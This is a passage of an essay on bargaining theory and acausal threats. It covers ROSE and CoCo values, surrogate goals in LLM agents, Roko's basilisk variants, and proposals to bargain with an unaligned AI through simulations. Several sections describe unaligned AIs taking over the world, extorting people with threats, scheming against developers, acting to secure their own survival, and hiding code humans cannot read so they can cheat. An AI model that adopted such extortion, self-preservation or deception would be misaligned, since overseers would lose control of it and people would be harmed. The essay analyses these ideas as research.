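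In general, if pressing the button costs Alice *c* and Bob *h*, and *h* is larger than *c*, Bob owes Alice (*h* − *c*) / 2. With *c* = 1 and *h* = 800, he would owe her 399.5, even though he started with 5. The formula has no upper limit, so under this rule threatening a worse torture always improves Alice's bargaining position.

In *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017), Kohlberg and Neyman extend the value to any number of players and use it to study corruption. In one example, a large number of people can produce nothing unless a regulator approves. The regulator's position is worth a quarter of everything they produce. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth 42%, but if either one's approval is enough, they are together worth only 8.5%. If the single regulator were punished for refusing approval without good reason, and the punishment were worth half of the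 lost output, its share would fall from 25% to about 6%. An AI that has no competitors and loses almost nothing by punishing people is in the best position this theory allows.

This doesn't mean that Kalai and Kalai were recommending extortion. Much of their longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), addresses an arbitrator who wants an efficient and fair outcome. But an agent that always follows the rule gives everyone it deals with a reason to build buttons.

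This worried Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on the AI Alignment Forum. In a summary of earlier work by the economist John Harsanyi, *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* (Diffractor, 2022) explains that to skew a bargain effectively, a threat must matter far more to the target than to the threatener, and the target must have no way to evade it. Roko's simulated torture fits this description rather well.

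Vanessa Kosoy, in a comment on the post, doubted there was a real problem. She thought the rule seems ugly because people's values already include empathy and because morality reflects agreements they have already reached. Thinking about threats feels like discarding those agreements and negotiating again. This may explain why the rule seems wrong between people, but it does little to reassure someone facing an AI that has no empathy and has made no such agreements.

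### Looking for a kinder rule

Kalai and Kalai proved that the CoCo value is the only rule that meets five conditions, so anyone who wants a different rule must give up at least one of them. In a follow-up post, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor drops the condition that having more options never leaves a player worse off. Kalai and Kalai thought it natural for an arbitrator to reward players for revealing their options, or at least not to punish them. But an extra option can hurt the player who has it. In the game of chicken, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does better than one who can swerve. Similarly, someone who would pay a machine that was bound to hurt her unless paid might reasonably refuse to pay an agent that could leave her alone.

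Diffractor first suggested allowing only disagreement points where each player does what is best for itself, given what the other does. Alice wouldn't press a button that lowers her own payoff by 1, so the disagreement point goes back to 5 and 5. But most games have many such points, with no obvious way to choose between them.

A commenter's deeper objection was that under an updateless or functional decision theory, a threat may be part of the best policy even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener, so nobody can rule it out on that ground alone. The commenter also noted that agents would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining so that they really would hurt the other side.

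### The ROSE value

Later in 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It came from a list of ten desirable properties that no single rule can satisfy in full. The ones that matter most here are:

- Nobody gets less than they could guarantee on their own.
- The players reach the largest possible total.
- A tiny change in somebody's payoffs changes the result only slightly.
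- If players acquire buttons that destroy each other's payoffs and cost nothing to press, the result stays the same.

The third property rules out an obvious fix, which is to have Bob do whatever he likes best if the talks fail. If he were almost indifferent between two actions, one of them disastrous for Alice, a trivial change in his tastes could move a large amount of money.

For two players, the ROSE value works like this:

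1. A coin toss gives one player the initiative.
2. That player commits to an action, assuming that the other will respond selfishly. She pays the other just enough to respond in the way that makes their total largest, and keeps the rest.
3. The other player accepts that she will get this amount. He proposes the best outcome available to them both and keeps whatever is left over.
4. Each player's ROSE value is the average of what they get under the two results of the toss.

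If the first hot-dog vendor has the initiative, he goes to the beach. The second vendor could make $100 by joining him, so he pays her $20 to go to the airport and keeps $580. If she has the initiative, she goes to the beach, where he could make $300 by joining her. She pays him $60 to go to the airport and would keep $140. He then offers to swap places so that she still ends up with $140 and he keeps the remaining $540.

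| | First vendor | Second vendor |
|---|---|---|
| **First has the initiative** | $580 | $100 |
| **Second has the initiative** | $540 | $140 |
| **ROSE value** | $560 | $120 |
| **CoCo value** | $440 | $240 |

The second vendor gets half as much as she did under the CoCo value, although she made no spiteful threat. ROSE is therefore a different view of what each player deserves, not just the CoCo value with the threats removed.

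It does stop Alice from gaining anything with her button. If she has the initiative and leaves the button alone, she gets 5. If she presses it, Bob's fallback and the total they have to share both drop by 8, and she gets 4. Giving Bob the initiative doesn't help her either, so the result stays at 5 and 5. Diffractor proved that this holds for any number of players and for buttons of any finite strength, as long as each button destroys a fixed amount whatever the other players do.

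In another of Diffractor's examples, two people settle on an acceptable deal and then discover that failing to agree means being eaten by sharks. Under ROSE, they generally shouldn't change the deal. The disagreement point still limits what each can demand, because either can walk away, but making it worse doesn't otherwise help anyone. However, this kind of bargain can have several ROSE solutions, and the players then have to bargain over which one to use.

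#### The baker's complaint

A commenter asked how an honest baker would make a living under this rule. Bob has baked some bread, and he can give it to Alice or put it in the bin. Either costs him nothing, so under ROSE she owes him one cent. The commenter answered that Bob should phone Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, she would agree to pay $1.01.

That covers his costs but gives him almost no profit. "Pay me or I'll bin the bread" has the same structure as "pay me or I'll press the button", because in both cases one player can make the other much worse off without losing anything himself. People see a difference because Alice's baseline is having no bread, but the rule ignores baselines. Ordinary haggling still works if both sides must agree on a price before anything happens. If the seller values something at $5 and the buyer at $13, ROSE still sets the price at $9. But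 a rule that ignores the power to destroy may also give little weight to the power to help, which promises depend on.

#### Threats with a condition attached

The theorem covers buttons that do the same damage whatever the target does. But Roko's AI makes a conditional threat, to punish people only if they don't help, and Diffractor admitted that ROSE only partly resists such threats.

In the original model of Roko's argument, Bob is the threatener, and Alice can leave him $10,000 or nothing. If Bob has the initiative, he commits to punishing her for leaving nothing, and she pays the $10,000. If Alice has the initiative, she commits to leaving nothing, and he gets nothing. Under ROSE, she pays the average, $5,000, so the threat still partly works. With the same two policies open to Bob, she would pay the full $10,000 under the CoCo value, and nothing if he expected her to refuse.

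The $5,000 would be the same if the punishment were a thousand times worse. Diffractor makes the general point that under ROSE, a threatener gains from a conditional threat in proportion to what it demands, not to how much the target would suffer. This helps against the basilisk, because that argument relies mostly on the size of the punishment. But ROSE still leaves Bob with a reason to threaten her.

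A threatener could also get around the rule by changing what it wants. Suppose Alice rewrites her goals so that pressing her button gains her 4 instead of losing her 1. She can now guarantee herself 9 by pressing it, and under ROSE nobody gets less than they could guarantee. Bob has to give her 4 to leave it alone. By Schelling's test her threat has become a warning, and the rule can't account for why her goals changed.

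In a comment on the proposal, Diffractor announced a new candidate that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work. Diffractor's later posts up to December 2024, mostly about updateless decision theory and other mathematics, don't include it, and nobody seems to have published a successor since.

### Giving the threatener something harmless to attack

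In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed making threats harmless to the target when they are carried out, rather than making them unprofitable. Suppose an AI agent runs Bob's business, and Alice tells it that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal whose only purpose is to attract threats. For example, he could make the agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as it does about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn $100 instead, which would cost her the same and work equally well on the agent. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

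In a made-up example, leaving the market would cost Bob $500, the advertisements would cost him $2,000, and his agent gives in 70% of the time. An ordinary threat costs him $950 on average, including $600 from the times his agent refuses. A threat to burn money costs him only $350 on average, and Alice's prospects are the same in both cases.

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves nobody worse off, however the bargaining would have gone. Another is an agreement between two AIs to settle any clash by a lottery that gives each the same odds of winning as a war would. They would have to keep bargaining as if a clash meant war, because otherwise each might demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* argues that such safeguards could matter because early advanced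 AIs might bargain badly, even if they were very capable in other ways.

Bob doesn't have to work out who has the stronger position or how much Alice deserves. Alice has no reason to object, but if the agent responds to real and harmless threats in the same way, she has no reason to prefer a harmless one either. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats, but a threatener who hadn't noticed the surrogate goal might then carry one out. Alice must also believe that the agent really cares about burnt money.

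### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can be given such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The aim was for a model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

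The researchers first had to get the models to respond sensibly to threats. Some models hardly ever gave in, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. The researchers suspect this is because people in the training text rarely make threats that the target doesn't care about. The researchers wrote longer instructions to correct both problems.

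They then compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of the desired responses. The third split the task into three separate conversations. In the first, the model decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model rewrote the threat as the equivalent ordinary one in the second conversation. In the third, it responded to the rewritten threat without being told of the change. The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

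The conversations are separate because a model might be less likely to give in to a threat identified as a surrogate, since carrying it out would not really hurt anyone.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Changed behaviour when money burned for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5% if the model reasoned step by step, over 10% if not |
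| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5% |

The last column comes from 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody is making a threat. A model that takes the surrogate goal too literally might, for instance, campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. The three-step method does well here because a model that finds no surrogate threat just answers the original question.

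Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and had little or no effect on tests of general ability. The simple prompt made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus much worse at some tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it didn't lower GPT-4's scores. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5, the weakest of these models and the only one the researchers fine-tuned, refused to rewrite threats so often that it gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

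These were old models by 2026, and newer ones would probably follow the instructions better. The more important limitation is that the experiments had no threatener. They show that a model can treat burnt money like damaging rumours, but not that anyone would choose to threaten it with burnt money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. They also point out that real conflicts are messier than their scenarios. For example, a target might run its own advertisements instead of refusing, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burnt money would be.

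### Using these ideas at a distance

The CoCo and ROSE values assume that the players can pay each other, and Kalai and Kalai list the need for binding agreements as one limit on their solution. Acausal bargainers have no money or courts, so they can compensate each other only in kind, as the forest and cathedral agents did. Diffractor replaces money with an imaginary currency, based on how much one player must give up at a particular outcome for the other to gain. This works for the CoCo value, but Diffractor hadn't managed to prove that a ROSE solution always exists in games without money.

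The two sides would also have to use the same rule. With her original button, Alice gets 8.5 under the CoCo value and 5 under ROSE, so she prefers CoCo, and no arbitrator can overrule her. Bob alone can decide never to pay more than ROSE allows. But that is a refusal policy, like the randomised refusals discussed earlier, and it protects him only if Alice takes it into account before committing to press the button.

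Surrogate goals require less of the threatener, which doesn't have to accept anyone's idea of fairness and loses nothing by switching to the harmless threat. It does need to know that the surrogate goal exists and is sincere, which might be the hardest part in ordinary life. But an acausal threatener already has to predict its target accurately, and its prediction might well include the surrogate goal. A threatener that committed itself after only a rough prediction of its target could miss the goal.

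People could build an AI with a surrogate goal from the start. A distant threatener could then threaten to waste the computing power it would otherwise use to simulate torture. The AI might still give in, and its builders would then lose whatever it conceded. Roko's donors couldn't protect themselves this way, because a person can't make herself dread wasted computing power as much as torture, and a good predictor would know if she was pretending.

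## 2022 to 2026: deals that offer rewards instead

Donors would need no protection from an AI that only rewarded people. One LessWrong commenter argued that competition would produce such an AI. Suppose that many possible AIs want people's help, and that each one's chance of existing depends entirely on how much help it attracts. The commenter compared four of them:

| AI | What helpers get | What everyone else gets | What it asks for |
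|---|---|---|---|
| Roko's Basilisk | Nothing | Punishment | Everything they have |
| Roko's Judge | A reward | Punishment | Everything they have |
| Roko's Discounter | A reward | Punishment | As little as a cent |
| Roko's Benefactor | A reward | Nothing | As little as a cent |

Each AI is supposed to attract more help than the one before it. The Judge offers more than the Basilisk, and the Discounter offers the same as the Judge in return for less help. The Benefactor attracts the most help because most people would rather nobody got tortured.

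That last step doesn't work for selfish people. Suppose a donor can help only one AI, and her cent is too small to affect which one wins. If she backs the Benefactor and the Discounter wins, the Discounter punishes her. If she backs the Discounter and the Benefactor wins, she only misses a reward. If the punishment is 100 times as bad as the reward is good, she should back the Discounter even if the Benefactor is 99% likely to win. So the Benefactor needs supporters who care about other people or who ignore threats, and if enough people ignored threats, the Basilisk's threat wouldn't work anyway.

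Another user replied that AIs in a bidding war could promise anything, since nothing would force them to keep their promises. The likely winner would be "Roko's Deceiver", which might charge rich people more, promise them larger rewards and swear them to secrecy. This seems right, because an honest Benefactor would have to show donors that it wasn't a Deceiver, and donors can't inspect either AI.

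### Paying an AI to spare people

A superintelligence could inspect other AIs and reward the ones that behaved well, whereas donors can't inspect a future superintelligence. Rolf Nelson suggested something like this on a message board in 2007. *Could Roko's basilisk acausally bargain with a paperclip maximizer?*, a LessWrong post, describes a scenario in which a friendly AI simulates unaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with human values. If a simulated paperclip maximiser takes over its world but spares the humans, the friendly AI makes some paperclips for it in the real universe. A real paperclip maximiser might then spare real humans, in case it is in one of the simulations.

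David Matolcsi worked out a detailed version in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024):

1. Humans build a superintelligence that shares their values, and go on to settle a large part of the universe.
2. They use a small fraction of their resources to simulate many civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over the world.
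3. When an unaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. It must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave people alone, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. If it does all this, the simulators give it 10 planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, the most it can expect is a server to run on.
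5. An unaligned AI that takes over the real Earth can't rule out that it is in a simulation, so it spares people too.

The AI must rewrite itself before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. If it waited and learned that its world was real, it would have nothing to gain by sparing anyone.

Suppose that sparing real people costs the AI one planet, and let *s* be its probability of being in a simulation. Sparing them is worthwhile if

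10 × *s* > 1 × (1 − *s*),

that is, if *s* is above 1/11, or about 9%. The simulators can raise *s* by running more simulations. If humans succeed in one world out of 100 and run 1,000 simulations there, there are 1,000 simulated takeovers for every 99 real ones. An AI that gives each of them equal weight will be 91% sure that it is in a simulation.

The humans who succeeded give up the planets for this deal, although they are already safe. Matolcsi admits that there is no trick, despite his title. Someone who values every settled planet equally should reject the deal, because it gives up 10 planets to save one. It appeals to people who care much more about whether their friends and children survive than about how many planets humanity ends up with. The gain comes from diminishing returns, as it does for the forest and cathedral agents. Matolcsi says he would contribute, and thinks a small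 number of people like him could provide enough planets.

#### Whether the deal is acausal

Radford Neal, a commenter on the earlier LessWrong post, asked what was supposed to be acausal about the bargain. The paperclip maximiser wants real paperclips. If it is in a simulation, sparing the simulated humans causes the friendly AI to make real paperclips, so an AI that follows CDT could accept the bargain. The post's author had assumed that such an AI would care only about rewards inside the simulation, but revised the post after Neal's comment.

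Neal thought that the friendly AI did need an acausal decision theory. The humans it hopes to save live in worlds it can't affect, so under CDT it would keep the planets. Similarly, in Roko's argument, Bob needs a logical decision theory but Alice doesn't.

An AI that follows a logical decision theory can also accept the deal, but the number of simulations no longer matters. It asks which policy produces the most paperclips across all the worlds where its reasoning occurs. Let *p* be the share of worlds in which humans succeed, *T* the total they pay in each of those worlds, and *K* the cost of sparing people in each of the others. A policy of sparing people is worthwhile if

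*p* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × *K*.

If humans succeed in one world out of 100 and an AI must give up one planet to spare people, the successful humans must give more than 99 planets in return. They could give them all to one simulated AI or divide them among many. Matolcsi accepts this, but would still run many simulations in case the AI reasons more simply.

#### When the offer becomes a threat

The deal is a promise and not a threat, because a paperclip maximiser that turns it down has as many paperclips as it would have had if nobody had run any simulations.

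Matolcsi also considers an AI that cares only about its own survival. He would demand more from it, because it has less use for the universe. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it hands power to a new AI that shares human values. They would give it a 50% chance of surviving if it merely spares people, and at most 25% if it harms them unnecessarily.

This offer may be a threat, depending on what the AI wants. An AI that wants as many surviving copies of itself as possible gains from every simulation, even if each copy has only a 25% chance of survival. But if it wants its average copy to do well, many copies with poor chances leave it worse off than if nobody had simulated it, and the simulators would be switching copies off only to influence it. Nate Soares argued that a sane AI of this second kind would recognise the threat and ignore it. Other commenters pointed out that anyone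 could run the same scheme on such an AI, so humans would have to compete for what it gave away. Matolcsi agreed that this part of his proposal would probably fail.

### Whether the survivors could afford it

Soares has argued since 2022 that good decision theory won't make an unaligned AI generous. In one of his examples, humans ask the AI for half the universe and plan to reward it later out of that half. If the AI refuses, it keeps the whole universe. If it agrees and the humans give back 1% of the universe, it ends up with 51%, so it does better by refusing, no matter how many simulations there are.

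Matolcsi's deal avoids the problem because humans in other worlds provide the reward. Soares doubted that there were enough of these humans. Someone who thinks humanity has a 20% chance of success might expect humans to succeed in 20% of worlds, or she might be unsure whether success is almost certain or almost impossible. If it is almost impossible, humans will also fail in nearly every world that resembles hers.

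Soares described this using the branches of many-worlds quantum mechanics. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, about 4 × 10²² branches fail for each one that succeeds. Even if the survivors spent everything they had, they would struggle to buy a single star for those in the failed branches.

Matolcsi found this far too pessimistic. A war over Taiwan, for example, could halt chip production and give people more time. He added that the successful worlds need not have been identical to this one until recently, because a civilisation that diverged 200 years ago could run the same simulations. Soares replied that this involves a trade-off. Worlds that diverged recently contain the same people, who would care most about being saved, but those worlds will mostly fail as well. Worlds that diverged long ago may succeed more often, but they have many more strangers to rescue.

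The price also depends on how much sparing people would cost the AI. One planet is probably too low, because an AI that couldn't strip Earth for materials might start expanding later. Matolcsi uses an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe out of reach for good. If aliens are expanding too, he thinks a year's delay could cost up to one part in 100 million. Using that higher figure, the survivors would have to pay:

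| Share of worlds where humans succeed | Share of their universe they must pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 part in 11 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 part in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | All of it |

The deal therefore works even if success is quite unlikely, but not if it is as unlikely as winning 75 coin tosses in a row. Even when the deal works, an AI in a hurry to take over before a rival might still kill a great many people first. Matolcsi would give such an AI a smaller reward, but doubts that losing a few planets would matter to an AI competing for the universe.

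#### Competing offers

Other AIs could make offers too. Soares imagines one that will turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turns its last planet into staples. Matolcsi expects humans to outbid it, because an AI that values all planets equally won't offer more than a planet is worth to it, while many people would give up far more than one planet to save Earth.

Another commenter suggested that an AI that had wiped out humanity could run simulations of its own that took little compute, so that young AIs would think they were probably in one of those. Matolcsi answered that for this to work, the AI would also have to offer larger rewards than the humans did.

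Soares also worried that the survivors wouldn't know what to offer. One failed world might produce an AI that wanted paperclips, and another an AI that wanted giant gold obelisks. In the simulation version, though, the survivors can see what each AI wants before they reward it.

Matolcsi eventually proposed a bet. While they were working out its terms, Soares withdrew one of his arguments, that survivors couldn't tell the civilisations that really failed from the far larger number that merely might have existed. He now agreed that survivors could wait until a nearby alien species was about to launch an unaligned AI, and use that species as their sample.

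Soares still thought the deal amounted to aliens buying people from an AI. The aliens could hide, then give two stars to an AI that had spent one star on its makers. Or they could introduce themselves, buy its makers for one star and give it a second star, with the same result. He expected life under such buyers to be "weird rather than nice", because it would depend on what the aliens wanted people for.

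#### A promise with a million years to reconsider

By the time the survivors have to hand over the reward, they no longer fear for their lives. Matolcsi worried that he himself might decide, a million years from now, that 10 planets was too much, so he wanted to commit in advance.

A commenter asked why his future self would feel bound by this, since an adult with money doesn't usually keep a childhood vow to spend it all on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought an adult might keep the vow if it covered only one part in 100 million of his money. The commenter replied that even that fraction could seem like a lot to someone who could do something worthwhile with every planet.

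The survivors are in the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker once she reaches the city. If they would predictably keep the planets, an AI that can predict them has no reason to spare anyone. The AI doesn't have to be certain that they will hand the planets over, but if it thinks there is only a 50% chance, they must offer twice as much.

A commenter, Buck, advised against a firm commitment because acausal trade could turn out to be dangerous in ways nobody yet understands. Matolcsi instead pledged that, if he lives to see a good future and nobody has found a serious objection to the scheme, he will argue for it and spend a significant part of his own resources on it. This weaker pledge is sensible, but it gives an AI less to rely on.

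### Cooperating with people who think alike

Evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, is cooperation with distant agents who reason much as people on Earth do but want different things. If the universe is big enough, it probably contains such agents. Under EDT, someone who gives weight to their goals gains evidence that they are giving weight to hers. ECL doesn't need a superintelligence to run simulations. Treutlein thinks humans might be able to cooperate this way, whereas trade based on mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AIs.

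His model sorts agents into types according to their goals and circumstances. Suppose that there are *n* agents, and that an agent of type *t* believes that any other agent has type *t′* with probability *p*(*t′* | *t*). Her expected utility is

what she does for herself + (*n* − 1) × the sum, over all types *t′*, of *p*(*t′* | *t*) × what an agent of type *t′* does for her.

When *n* is very large, the first term hardly matters. Other agents control nearly everything she cares about, and her own choice matters mainly as evidence about theirs. If she compromises, that is evidence that agents with other goals will help her, but also that distant agents who share her goals will compromise and spend less on those goals. She gains only if she expects the help to outweigh that loss. If she thinks everyone shares her goals, she has nobody to trade with.

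As in the trade between the forest and cathedral agents, the cost of doubt depends on how fast returns diminish. In Treutlein's example with two equally common types, the gains are:

| Chance that a distant agent is of the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

The last column assumes a billion units of resources. ECL could therefore be very valuable to agents whose resources have rapidly diminishing returns and who believe that many others reason as they do but want different things.

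#### Choosing one compromise

The agents also have to choose the same compromise without discussing it. Treutlein uses the dependency equilibrium, in which every agent does as well as it can given what its choice indicates about the others' choices. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one example. He proves that any outcome at least as good for every type as having no deal is also a dependency equilibrium, so the agents still have a great many compromises to choose from.

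Treutlein prefers to choose a deal using Nash's bargaining rule. Several simple principles support this rule, so agents who reason alike might settle on it independently. He rejects putting everyone's utility functions on a common scale and maximising their sum, because this can leave some agents worse off than if they had stayed out.

Nash's rule still needs a disagreement point, and this can bring threats back in. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players would get 3 each without a deal and could get 4 each by cooperating. But the second player also has a spiteful option that would lower its own payoff by 1 and the first player's by 6. If that outcome is the disagreement point, Nash's rule gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75. The first player gets less than it would without a deal, yet the result is still a dependency equilibrium. So agents that cooperate because they think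 alike could also arrive at deals shaped by threats.

#### Breaking away from the group

Even a compromise without threats can be unstable, because some of the agents may do better by making a separate deal. Suppose a third agent, which values empty desert, joins the forest and cathedral agents. In this example, with made-up figures, a compromise between all three leaves each 3 better off. If the forest and cathedral agents trade only with each other, they gain 4 each but cover more of the desert, and the third agent ends up worse off than if nobody had traded. The first two therefore have a reason to leave the larger deal, and the third has no way to stop them.

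Treutlein shows that a stable compromise always exists if each agent's contributions simply add up and if, when a group breaks away, the remaining agents choose whichever of their efficient options is worst for that group. If the remaining agents instead go back to pursuing their own goals, there may be no stable compromise. In some cases, every stable compromise leaves some agent worse off than it would be with no deal, so a deal can harm a bystander even when nobody threatens anyone.

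An AI's designers could also prevent it from making such deals. The LessWrong post *Acausal trade barriers* describes Clippy, which values paperclips, and Stapley, which values staples. Each can make either one of what it wants or 10 of what the other wants. They reason identically, so both cooperate and each gets 10 of what it wants.

The designers then subtract from Clippy's score the number of paperclips there would have been if an unlikely accident had kept Clippy from being switched on. Stapley wouldn't know about the accident and would still make 10 paperclips, so cooperating now scores 10 − 10 = 0. Making its own paperclip scores 1 − 0 = 1. If the designers change Stapley's score in the same way, both defect.

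The change should also block acausal threats. If Stapley would destroy paperclips to punish Clippy without knowing whether Clippy had ever been switched on, the subtraction cancels that loss too, so Clippy would have no reason to give in. However, the change also stops Clippy from trading, and the protection fails against agents that can check whether Clippy exists.

### Patrons who want opposite things

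An agent can also reward others for how they treat a third party, an arrangement known as acausal patronage. For example, suppose three programs play prisoner's dilemmas, and each can read the others' code. DefectBot always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it and defect against DefectBot. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot, which makes it DefectBot's patron.

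With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating with DefectBot costs a player $1,000. Cooperation from PrudentBot or TrollBot is worth about $1 million, but no player can earn it from both. A player who expects to meet one of them, but doesn't know which, should therefore treat DefectBot in the way the more likely one rewards. If they are equally likely, the expected reward is the same either way, so the player might as well defect against DefectBot and keep the $1,000.

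This is the many-gods objection with rewards in place of punishments, and promises are no easier to predict here than threats. A donor can safely ignore two promises that cancel out, but two opposing threats put her in danger whatever she does.

### Wanting to be predictable

Promises have one clear advantage, which appears in a variation on the model of Roko's argument. Suppose instead of punishing Alice, Bob can give her something that costs him $4,000 and is worth $15,000 to her. As before, he wants her to leave him $10,000, and she gives in to threats she believes.

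| | Alice can read Bob's code | Alice can't read it |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob's plan is to punish her** | Alice −$10,000, Bob +$10,000 | Nothing happens |
| **Bob's plan is to reward her** | Alice +$5,000, Bob +$6,000 | Nothing happens |

If Bob plans to punish her, Alice would pay up to $10,000 to avoid reading his code. If he plans to reward her, they both want her to read it, and they both want him to be able to predict that she will leave the money. Threats usually give at least one side a reason to avoid information. A target who would give in is better off not knowing about the threat, and a threatener may want to commit before learning that the target would refuse.

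This explains why people reacted so differently to the two proposals. Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post partly because he thought understanding such a threat could only hurt the reader. Matolcsi says his main reason for writing was to give a future AI evidence that humans would deliver the promised reward. If his argument is sound, people and the AI both benefit when the AI reads it.

But this common interest lasts only while both sides intend to keep the deal. Bob would gain another $4,000 by breaking his promise once Alice has left the money, so he would like her to mistake him for someone who keeps promises. Soares points out that an honest AI has a strong incentive to make its mind easy to understand, but a dishonest one has an even stronger incentive to seem so. The dishonest AI could leave a few obscure parts in its code that other superintelligences could interpret but humans couldn't,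 then cooperate with anyone able to read those parts and cheat everyone else.

Being predictable also doesn't determine how many planets the survivors give the AI. Suppose humans succeed in half of all worlds, so an AI would spare Earth for anything over one planet, and the survivors would give up to a million. Both sides would gain from any number in between, but commitment races can ruin promises as well as threats. If the AI has committed to holding out for half a million planets and the survivors have committed to giving 10, the AI destroys Earth even though both sides would have preferred a deal.

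The survivors also have to avoid paying a ransom. An AI that kills people because it wants Earth's materials isn't making a threat by Schelling's test, since it would kill them even if nobody could pay. But if AIs expect humans to pay for Earth's safety, an AI with no use for Earth has a reason to become one that would destroy it. Matolcsi tries to remove a similar incentive by adding a rule. If a capable AI chooses not to scheme and lets its developers train it to share human values, the simulators will save a copy of it from before the training and reward that copy at least as well as an AI that takes over the world and then hands it back.
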